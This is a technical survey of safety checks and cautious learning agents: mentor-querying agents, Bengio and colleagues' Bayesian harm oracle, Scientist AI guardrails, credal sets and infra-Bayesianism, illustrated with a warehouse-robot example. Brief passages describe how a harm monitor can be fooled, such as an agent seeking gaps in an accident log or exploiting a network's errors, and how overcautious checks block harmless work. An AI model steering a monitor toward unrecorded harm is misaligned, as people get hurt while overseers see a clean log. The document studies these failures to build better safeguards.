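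Their agent guesses what the mentor would do and checks whether the present situation is close enough to one where the mentor actually chose that action. If not, it asks the mentor. As the planned running time $T$ grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world with traps. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap can't be counted as successful.

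This caution persists because it isn't a belief that learning could revise. The agent asks less often only because fewer situations are unfamiliar, and its test of familiarity is stricter the longer it is planned to run. But in the 2025 result, the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has for complex environments.

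This approach and Cohen and Hutter's both depend on a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere, and it learns only where it can be sure a mistake would not be catastrophic. An agent that always begins by exploring can suffer infinite expected loss in the same setting.

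## A safety check that relies on the most worried plausible theory

Even without a mentor, a separate system can check each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. A theory here is a world-model that also gives a probability of harm.

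The check works like a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee goes by the highest risk any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. In practice some theories are much more plausible than others, so the check needs a rule for when to ignore a theory.

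Suppose the warehouse robot proposes to use the ramp, and the check blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold $C$ of 10 percent.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that the ramp collapses | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp is sound | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| The ramp is slightly worn | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| The ramp is badly worn | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The ramp is cracked | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |

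The last column adds up to the average risk, 4.4 percent, so a check that used the average would let the robot go ahead.

### Independent data

The first rule in the paper picks the theory with the highest product of weight and risk:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau,D),$$

where $D$ is the data, $x$ is the proposed action and its circumstances, and $H$ is harm. The check then uses the risk that $\tilde\tau$ predicts. In the table this is the cracked-ramp theory, so the check takes the risk to be 90 percent and blocks the action.

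Bengio and colleagues analyse this rule for observations that are independent and drawn from the same distribution. They assume that the theories are countable, that the true one has a positive prior probability, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the true theory's weight goes to one with probability one (Proposition 3.1, which follows from Doob's consistency theorem). After some number $N$ of observations, the chosen theory's risk is also never below the true risk (Proposition 3.3). This is because, once the true theory has the highest weight, a rival can have a higher product of weight and risk only if it predicts a higher risk.

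Before that point, the rule can fail badly. Suppose a false theory has 96 percent of the weight and a true theory has 4 percent. Under the false theory, the risk of harm is 5 percent, while under the true theory harm is certain. Multiplying weight by risk gives 4.8 percent for the false theory and 4 percent for the true one, so the check uses the false theory's 5 percent risk and allows a disastrous action.

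Nobody can calculate $N$ in advance, because it depends on how much the true theory's predictions differ from its rivals'. On average, each observation adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true theory and a rival to the log odds in favor of the true theory. Suppose the true risk is 0.1 percent, a rival puts it at 90 percent, and the two theories start with equal weights. The check will use the rival until its weight falls below 1/900 of the true theory's. If a warning light comes on half the time and the rival predicts 60 percent, this takes about 330 observations. If the rival predicts 51 percent, it takes about 34,000.

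When the true risk is exactly zero, the check may never stop overestimating it. The true theory's product is then zero, so any theory that predicts some risk has a larger one, however little weight it has left. The check can therefore keep blocking an action even as the posterior probability that the action is harmless approaches one.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the check may never settle if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but one theory gives heads a 60 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. Each flip multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds around $4\times10^{17}$ to one in favor of the leading theory. Even so, the lead changes infinitely often. If only one of the two theories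 predicts harm, the check will forever swing between near certainty of harm and near certainty of safety.

### Data that depend on the agent's choices

As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, so its later observations come from a different distribution than its earlier ones. The posterior may also never settle on one theory, because the agent may never try the actions that would distinguish the theories.

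Proposition 4.2, which underlies the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, gives a weaker assurance. For any $\delta$, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. Such a fall can be permanent. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10 percent and assigns a 1 percent probability to the agent's first observation, while its only rival assigns that observation a probability of 100 percent. The true theory's weight then drops to about 0.11 percent, and it stays there if the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. If only the true theory predicted a danger, one unlucky observation has permanently removed nearly all of the agent's caution about it.

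By Proposition 4.3, this assurance implies that the true risk is at most the highest product of weight and risk, divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. This limit is often useless because it exceeds 100 percent. With $\delta$ at 5 percent and a prior of 10 percent, the limit is 200 times the product, so the 2.7 percent in the table gives a limit of 540 percent.

The better rule starts by ranking the theories by posterior weight, $p_1\ge p_2\ge p_3$ and so on. It keeps the $n$th theory if

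$$p_n\;\ge\;\alpha\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n),$$

and then uses the highest risk that any theory it has kept predicts. With $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-offs for the four ramp theories are 6, 8.5, 9.7 and 10 percent. The check keeps the first three theories, takes the risk to be 5 percent and allows the action. With $\alpha=0.02$ it also keeps the cracked-ramp theory, which has 3 percent of the weight against a cut-off of 2 percent, and it blocks the action.

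The sum in brackets is never more than one, so the check keeps every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory will always be among them, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$\alpha<\delta\times(\text{prior probability of the true theory}).$$

This is Proposition 4.4. It implies Proposition 4.5, which states that, with the same probability, the check never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. For 95 percent confidence and a prior of 10 percent on the true theory, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005. But a designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior. If the prior is set by program length and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, $\alpha$ has to be below about $4\times10^{-32}$.

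Cohen and Hutter's agent stays safe because it keeps a *false* model in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. This check's guarantee depends only on keeping the true theory. False alarms add nothing to the guarantee, but they can last as long as that agent's false model. Suppose the true theory has 90 percent of the weight, and a second theory, which differs only in predicting that the ramp collapses, has 4.5 percent. With $\alpha=0.005$, the check keeps the second theory and blocks the robot from using the ramp, so the robot never gets the evidence that would refute that theory. A smaller $\alpha$ strengthens the guarantee but keeps more theories that raise false alarms.

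### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game with ten actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists, updates by Bayes' rule, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards.

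If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the check rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes at several values of the threshold $C$.

| Check | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the true theory | Near zero when $C$ is small, high at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
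| Posterior average | Zero when $C$ is small, frequent when it is larger | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Worst kept theory, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, then lower as early deaths cut episodes short |
| Worst kept theory, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Worst kept theory, $\alpha$ near 0 | Low | Low |
| Highest weight × risk | Low | Low |

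The first check is only a benchmark, since a real system wouldn't know the true theory. Even that check can't make a 10 percent threshold safe, because 25 steps with a 10 percent risk each give a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

At the first step, a low $\alpha$ blocks almost every arm. All 1,024 lists start with equal weight, so any $\alpha$ below 1/1,024 keeps all of them, including the one on which every feature pays. The explosion limit is about 4.1. On that worst list, an arm with three features has a 13 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so with $C$ at 10 percent the check allows only arms with two features or fewer. About 5 percent of arms qualify. In 57 percent of episodes none of the ten arms does, and the episode ends before the agent acts. With $C$ at 1 percent, this happens in about 90 percent of episodes. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta/1{,}024$, so every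 setting it covers starts out this cautious.

A high $\alpha$ fails in the opposite way. In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random, with no check and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the risk estimate from the worst theory kept was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

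The experiment doesn't show that a worst-case rule is better than a simple average. It also favoured the average, because the hidden list came from the same distribution as the agent's prior, and a designer would want the worst-case rule mainly for cases where the prior is wrong. 25 steps are also too few to show whether caution survives a long safe record.

### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

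All these guarantees assume that the data record harm correctly. Suppose the warehouse has an automatic accident log, and one theory defines "harm" as someone being hurt while another defines it as the log recording an injury. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same entries, so even after ten thousand shifts the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

Now suppose a sensor fails, and the log records no injury when the robot hurts a worker, though the warehouse cameras show it. If such an omission had a 1 percent chance under the injury theory and was certain under the log theory, the odds shift a hundredfold towards the log theory. If the two theories started with equal weights, a second omission makes the odds 10,000 to one. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the check then drops the injury theory.

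From then on, the check estimates the chance of a log entry. It will allow the robot to do something sure to hurt a person, as long as the sensor can't detect the harm. Proposition 4.5 still holds in a sense, but it now limits the risk of *recorded* harm, because the log theory is the one that correctly predicts the data. The supervisors may notice nothing, because the check is still running with the same $\alpha$ and the log they would normally consult to see whether it works contains no harm.

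An agent could also cause this by seeking out the rare situations in which the log fails. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial defence. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the probability that the check keeps both theories for as long as the log works goes to one. If the injury theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the check can block the *first* attempt at tampering. This doesn't help if the sensor's battery runs out. Once the log has failed, the evidence begins to count against the injury theory, which the defence relies on.

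### Scientist AI and the open problems

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. One is that the agent may be too cautious, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Nobody has shown how much this would limit an agent, but they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Three other problems concern computation, namely how to estimate the posterior, how to find a cautious theory quickly enough to check each action, and how to make do with partial theories when complete ones are too large. The remaining two are how to give a probability to a description of harm in ordinary language, and how to allow for errors in a neural network that only approximates the right answer. An agent might learn to exploit those errors.

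Much of the later work comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that rejects another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because a probability that depends on such a premise may be undefined. This rule is fixed, so safe experience would not weaken the caution it creates in some unprecedented situations.

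The fullest account is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train a neural network, $Q$, to approximate the posterior average, and no longer search for the most worried plausible theory. The guardrail withholds an answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\;\ge\;\alpha,$$

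where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This $\alpha$ is a limit on the increase in the log-odds of harm and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ of the 2024 paper.

An average can still give a small fear a lot of influence if the background risk is low. Let that risk be $b$, and suppose a theory with weight $p$ says that an action is certain to cause harm, while the others say it makes no difference. When $p$ and $b$ are both small, the action raises the risk from $b$ to about $b+p$, so the guardrail blocks it as long as

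$$p\;\ge\;b\,(e^{\alpha}-1).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a background risk of one in 10,000, a weight of 0.017 percent is enough. The same guardrail would block the ramp in the first table, because 4.4 percent is far above one in 10,000. Like the earlier check, it relaxes once evidence has reduced $p$ far enough, but it does not relax for a fear that no evidence bears on.

On approximation error, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a property they call epistemic caution. As computing power for training grows, the share of questions on which the network seriously underestimates a risk goes to zero. A serious underestimate could be, for example, a probability below 1 percent when the exact posterior is above 2 percent. But they assume that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, and the result follows from this in a few lines. The network can also still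 make errors on very rare questions, which may include those about unprecedented catastrophes.

Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a network that systematically hides a harmful plan. Such a network would have to underestimate risk many times, in a coordinated way. In one example, it has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each error occurred in one network in a hundred, independently of the others, only one network in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. This figure is only an illustration. The theorem itself assumes that, among equally accurate networks, training doesn't greatly increase the share that are dangerous.

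The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it leaves open whether the exact posterior gives enough weight to the hazards that matter. If misleading data have made a real hazard look improbable, a network that reproduces the posterior perfectly will also reproduce its misplaced confidence.

Scientist AI's way of handling records could help with the accident log. The design would turn most sources into statements about who said what. "The log lists no injuries" would then be a fact, while "nobody was hurt" would be a hypothesis that medical records or witness accounts could make less probable. But the design accepts direct measurements as facts, so if it classed the failed sensor's reading as a direct measurement, the error would enter the data as a fact.

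A network's answers may also depend on how a question is worded. A checker might put the risk of a collapse at 1 percent when asked directly, yet say that the ramp has a 10 percent chance of being wet and a 50 percent chance of collapsing if it is. The last two figures imply a risk of at least 5 percent, so with a threshold of 2 percent, whether the robot may go depends on the wording. Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier models avoid them without that training, and cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules of probability.

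The closest result on overcaution is Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on how often their Golden Handcuffs agent falls short of its best mentor, but that limit doesn't apply to a separate check. The 2026 safety theorem assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice and doesn't limit how often the guardrail may withhold one. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

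## Agents that plan for the worst prior in a set

Nearly all the agents and checks so far start from a single prior, and a designer may find it hard to defend any one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of deciding how strongly to believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who settles on 0.75 may have no good reason to prefer it to 0.75001. Philosophers and statisticians who find such precision unjustified represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set.

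An agent with a credal set, which is a set of priors, updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected value across the set is highest, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does.

Suppose one prior in the warehouse robot's set assigns a 5 percent chance to the ramp collapsing and another assigns 60 percent. If using the ramp is worth 1 when it holds and 0 when it collapses, its worst expected value is 0.4, so the robot keeps to its usual route, which is worth 0.6. The priors in the set have no weights, so a single pessimistic one can rule out an action. The top-$\beta$ set, however, includes a pessimistic model only while its posterior probability is high enough.

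Whether this agent's pessimism fades, stays or grows depends on which priors the designer puts in the set.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley (1996) proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag when nobody knows even which colours are possible. For a battery that either catches fire or doesn't, the model's set of priors contains every Beta$(st,\,s(1-t))$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 and $s$ fixed. Each prior is equivalent to an imaginary record of $s$ shifts, but the number of those shifts that ended in a fire varies between priors.

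After $n$ real shifts with $k$ fires, the expected hazard lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

Before any data, this range runs from 0 to 1. After $n$ shifts without a battery fire, its upper limit is $s/(n+s)$. With $s=2$, that is 2 percent after 98 shifts and 0.1 percent after 1,998.

According to Hutter (2009, *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*), Walley suggested setting $s$ between 1 and 2. Bernard (2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*) explains that $s$ is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the initial range. As $s$ approaches zero, the robot treats fire as impossible after one safe shift, and as $s$ grows without limit, it never learns anything. With $s=1$ and only two possible outcomes, the range is just wide enough to include the answers that the usual "uninformative" priors and standard significance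 tests give to simple questions about the hazard.

The model also gives the same answer however one divides the possible outcomes into categories. Suppose one of six marbles drawn so far is red. With $s=1$, the probability that the next is red lies between 1/7 and 2/7. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would say 25 percent if the categories are "red" and "other", but 12.5 percent if there are ten colours. This consistency matters for an agent whose designers can't list everything that might happen.

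The fading is limited in two ways. First, no member gives any weight to a hazard of exactly zero, so even after a long safe record, the worst member with $s=2$ gives only about a 25 percent chance that the record will double without a fire. Second, $n$ counts only exposures, so the upper probability of disaster stays at 100 percent for any action the robot has never tried. The robot therefore won't work its first shift unless someone else makes it.

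### Imperfect observations

Even on the job, the robot may learn nothing if its smoke detector is imperfect. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) study sets of priors like Walley's, which let the probability of the next outcome range from 0 to 1 but constrain some other quantities. They prove that this range stays at 0 to 1 after learning if the observed record has a positive probability under every possible hazard and that probability varies continuously with the hazard.

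Suppose the detector misses one fire in a thousand. If every shift ended in a fire, ten silent shifts would have a probability of $10^{-30}$. But the set includes a prior that puts all but $10^{-32}$ of its weight on hazards extremely close to 1. After the ten silent shifts, that prior still puts at least 99 percent of its weight there, because the record can shift the odds only by a factor of $10^{30}$. After a thousand silent shifts, the same is true of an even more extreme prior in the set. With a perfect detector, a silent shift would be impossible if fire were certain, and the upper limit would fall as Walley's formula predicts.

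The result holds for any error rate above zero, however small. With a single ordinary prior, a one-in-a-billion error rate would hardly change the answer, so statisticians usually ignore it. Piatti and colleagues show that for Walley's set the type of error matters too. The upper probability of fire falls below 1 only if the robot gets at least one reading that a fire could never produce, so the detector must never miss a fire, though it can sometimes give false alarms.

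They conclude that people shouldn't start real statistical problems from such weak beliefs. A designer who wants the robot to learn can leave out the near-certain priors, for instance by keeping $t$ below 0.99. But the robot then starts with a definite opinion, which the model was meant to avoid.

### Belief inertia

An agent can also fail to learn from perfect observations if there is no limit to how stubborn the priors in its set can be. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses an example from James M. Joyce. You know nothing about a coin's bias, so your set includes every distribution over it. You then see 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Each member moves towards one half, but for any probability between 0 and 1, some member still assigns it to heads on the next flip.

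Joyce considered excluding priors that start out too extreme or that rule out whole ranges of bias. Vallinder proves that this doesn't help. Suppose the robot's set contains every beta prior whose expected hazard is between 1 and 50 percent. A prior that starts at 49.5 percent with an imaginary record of 98,000 shifts still gives an expected hazard of 49 percent after 1,000 safe shifts, as does one with 98 million imaginary shifts after a million safe shifts. Every prior in the set would eventually converge on the battery being safe, but the worst-case hazard across the set never falls.

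For learning to be possible, the set of priors needs a limit on the sum of the two beta parameters, which $s$ provides in Walley's model. Vallinder suggests that keeping their ratio within fixed limits is enough. This can't be right, because the ratio fixes only the expected hazard, and both parameters can still be arbitrarily large.

Joyce accepted inertia in cases like the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing doesn't know how to learn from the data either. Vallinder replies that inertia would then affect almost every question. Joyce wants people to include in their set every distribution compatible with their evidence. Before they have any evidence, that is nearly every distribution, so their probability for any open question ranges from 0 to 1 and stays there until the evidence logically settles the question.

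Others have defended credal sets. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, answers the problem by placing constraints on the set as a whole. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets doesn't suffer from inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* finds that the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, where Bayesian updating is only a special case, avoids inertia in very broad circumstances.

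A designer can avoid most of this dispute, since a robot need not hold every prior its evidence allows. The designer can then use stubborn priors to make the robot permanently pessimistic, even about a hazard it meets every day. But such a robot would never do a job that its worst prior rules out, however long its safe record.

### A set in which pessimism grows

Suppose the designers trust a main model $P$ but allow a small chance $\varepsilon$ that it is wrong in some way they can't foresee. Their set contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$, where $Q$ can be any distribution. This looks mild because, if $P$ rules out a disaster, no member of the set initially gives it a probability above $\varepsilon$.

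Now let some data $D$ arrive. One possible $Q$ gave exactly these data a probability of one and predicts disaster at the next step. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)P(D)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $P(D)=0.001$, this is 91 percent. The weight rises after any event, even a harmless one, to which $P$ gave a probability below 1. Suppose a lamp in the warehouse turns green or red at random on each shift, and $P$ predicts everything else perfectly.

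| Lamp signals seen | $P(D)$ | Worst-case chance of disaster next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 99.99% |

The lamp is unrelated to any danger, yet the robot becomes more pessimistic with each signal. If the robot ignored the lamp, it would stay at 1 percent.

A $Q$ that assigns all its probability to one particular sequence of ten signals will almost certainly be wrong. But the set contains a different $Q$ for every sequence, and the agent picks the worst one after seeing the signals, much as the assessors of reactor software picked the worst prior after seeing the test record. The robot can therefore know in advance that, after any ten signals, it will assign 91 percent probability to what it fears.

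This makes the robot abandon its plans. Suppose the ramp is worth 0.9 under $P$, the usual route is worth 0.6 for certain, and the only possible disaster is the ramp collapsing. Before the first signal, a plan to take the ramp after the tenth signal has a worst expected value of $0.99\times0.9=0.891$, so the robot adopts it. After ten signals, the ramp's worst expected value has fallen to about 0.08, and the robot takes the usual route.

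### Dropping members that predicted badly

One remedy is to ignore theories in the set that explained the data poorly. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, keep a theory only if the probability it gave to the data is at least $\alpha$ times the highest that any theory in the set gave. They repeat the test on all the data after each observation, so a theory that failed earlier can return.

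In the simplest case, each theory specifies a fixed hazard $\theta$ per shift. After $n$ safe shifts, a hazard stays in the set if $(1-\theta)^n\ge\alpha$, so the worst remaining hazard is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$. With $\alpha=0.1$ that is about $2.3/n$, close to the value Walley's model gives with $s=2$. After 100 safe shifts, the robot still considers hazards of up to 2.3 percent. If three of the next ten shifts end in a fire, the set again includes hazards of up to about 7 percent.

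The test also removes belief inertia. The prior with 98,000 imaginary shifts assigned 1,000 safe shifts a probability below $10^{-290}$, while other priors in that set assigned them almost 99 percent, so that prior fails the test.

Epstein and Schneider apply their rule to investors who are unsure of the average return on shares. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the historical volatility of American shares, uncertainty about the long-run average lowers their worst-case estimate to about 1.1 percentage points a month below the observed average after ten years, and about 0.5 points below it after forty. These investors therefore buy more shares as they gather more data. In the same problem, a Bayesian with a standard (logarithmic) attitude to risk invests the same amount for a given average, regardless of how many years of data it is based on.

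Some pessimism can survive the test by design. Epstein and Schneider describe a series of urns, each with five balls. One ball is the same colour in every urn, decided by a coin toss at the start. For each draw, a new administrator chooses the other four, which must include at least one black and one white. If 60 percent of many draws are black, the agent becomes sure that the fixed ball is black. But the next administrator might add only one black ball, so the worst-case chance of drawing black stays at 40 percent forever. Similarly, a robot that gets each battery from a different, unknown supplier could learn whether its charger is faulty while remaining just as wary of the next battery. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which doubt can persist even with a single unchanging urn.

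The test doesn't directly affect predictions about untried actions, because theories that differ only about the untried ramp pass or fail together. If the ramp is deadly under any of the better predictors, the robot will stay off it permanently.

The robot can still lose its pessimism about the ramp for an unrelated reason. Suppose the only theory that predicts a bad outcome on the ramp also predicts that the lamp turns green 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50. With $\alpha=0.1$, that theory will typically fail the test after about 110 signals, and the robot will drive onto the ramp without having learned anything about it. To prevent this, a designer could pair every theory with one that differs only in predicting a bad outcome on the ramp, much as Ebtekar and Cohen do.

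The test also doesn't stop pessimism from growing when $Q$ can be anything. After ten lamp signals, the mixture whose $Q$ predicted them all gave those signals a probability of 0.011. A mixture whose $Q$ predicted some other sequence gave them only 0.00097, less than a tenth as much. With $\alpha=0.1$, the test keeps the first mixture and drops the second, although the first one's $Q$ matched the signals only by luck. A prior based on program length avoids this, because a program that lists ten random signals needs about ten extra bits. Those bits make its weight about 1,024 times smaller, which cancels the advantage it gains by predicting the signals.

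### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis in this theory is itself a credal set. For example, a hypothesis might require every second lamp signal to be green and place no constraint on the others. An agent can learn that this hypothesis is true without working out what controls the other signals, and it plans as if an adversary chose them.

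The theory also has an update rule that stops the robot from abandoning its plan. Each member of the set is a pair $(m,b)$, which infra-Bayesians call an a-measure, instead of a probability distribution. The measure $m$ gives weights to possible futures, and the offset $b$ is a fixed amount of value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the offset distinguishes the approach from an ordinary credal set. If $f$ is the reward in each future, the pair's value is $\int f\,dm+b$, and the agent uses the lowest value in the set.

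Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and its plan would have earned $g$ if $L$ had not happened. Each pair then becomes

$$(m,b)\;\longmapsto\;\Bigl(m|_L,\; b+\int_{\text{not }L} g\,dm\Bigr),$$

where $m|_L$ is the part of $m$ that agrees with the observation. Bayes' rule would now scale up each member separately until its weights summed to one, which is how a $Q$ with 1 percent of the weight came to have 91 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent rescales all members by the same amount, which doesn't change its choice. It also remembers what each member expected in the cases that didn't happen.

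In the lamp example, the robot has seen ten signals and had planned to take the ramp whatever they were. The ramp's worst value, counting the offset, is still 0.8910. For the usual route, the worst member is now one whose $Q$ predicted different signals followed by a collapse of the ramp. The usual route's worst value is therefore 0.8907, slightly below the ramp's, so the robot takes the ramp as planned and its caution stays at the level the designers chose.

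Whether such an agent learns to do well is a question about regret, the gap between what it earns and what some standard of comparison would have earned. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among slot machines, each of which has a credal set in place of a fixed distribution of rewards. Over $N$ rounds, the regret is

$$N\,V^{*}-\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t,$$

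where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^{*}$ is the best average reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets. If the best machine might pay anything from 0.4 to 0.8 on average, the agent only has to learn to earn 0.4 a round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is the usual standard in a related field. Low regret therefore doesn't require the agent to give up its pessimism about whatever the true hypothesis leaves open.

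In one special case, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as $D^2\sqrt{N}$, apart from slower-growing factors, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the problem and $N$ is the number of rounds. Earlier work shows that a bound of $D\sqrt{N}$ is possible in that case. Ignoring constants, with ten dimensions and a million rounds, the average regret per round is at most 0.1 under the first bound and 0.01 under the second. Kosoy left the extension to reinforcement learning open, and Appel and Kosoy took it up in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

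Computing the right choice quickly is a separate problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes that efficient learning is possible in a related setting, where the adversary can't concentrate too much probability on any outcome and the learner has a fast way to find the best hypothesis for given data. But the learner in that setting already knows the credal set, which an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn.

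These results don't show that pessimism about an untried action will last. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, belongs to a family of methods that are optimistic about uncertain options. It is pessimistic about what will happen under a given hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it will try an untested machine to find out how good it is. This does no lasting harm when a bad round has no effect on the next one. If trying the machine could cause permanent harm, the agent would need other protection, such as a mentor.

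### Reading AIXI's missing probability as ignorance

Some of AIXI's world-models leave part of the probability of the next percept unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter explore the consequences of treating this missing probability as ignorance instead of the agent's death. If a model gives 60 percent to a quiet shift and 39 percent to a warning light, the remaining 1 percent could be split between them in any way. The model then represents every distribution that gives the quiet shift 60 to 61 percent and the light the rest.

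The Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to one, turns such a set into a single value. For these models, it equals the lowest expected value in the set. If the worst possible reward is zero, the worst way to fill in the missing probability is to assign it to zero reward forever. The result is then AIXI's usual value, so on this reading AIXI already plans for the worst case.

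The two readings give different values when the worst reward isn't zero. One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but has a 50 percent chance each time that no further percept arrives. Rewards count half as much with each step. Always taking the first action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the second is worth 2/3, so the agent should avoid it. If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 forever, so always taking the second action is worth 4/3 and the agent should take it.

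On the ignorance reading, every member of the credal set is a complete probability distribution, so subtracting 1 from every reward no longer makes an agent seek death.

This pessimism also fades with experience, because the missing probability at AIXI's next step goes to zero. But the range of possible forecasts can stay as wide as it was for actions AIXI never takes.

Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore the models that have stopped predicting and rescale the other forecasts, which leaves no worst case to plan for. Planning for the worst case has a technical advantage, because under fairly general conditions a program can approximate the worst-case value ever more closely from below. But this advantage isn't evidence that the unknown is dangerous, so a designer who wants the agent to treat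 it as dangerous needs another reason.

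## Neural networks that forget what they were taught to fear

No computer can carry out exact Bayesian updating in a complex world, so developers train neural networks instead. A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and each training step adjusts the weights to fit the latest examples a little better. The same weights produce the network's answers to everything else, so those answers can change too. A network can therefore lose its caution about a danger without any evidence that the danger has gone.

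### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning agent. A DQN estimates the total reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its recent experience in a replay buffer and learns from small random batches drawn from it.

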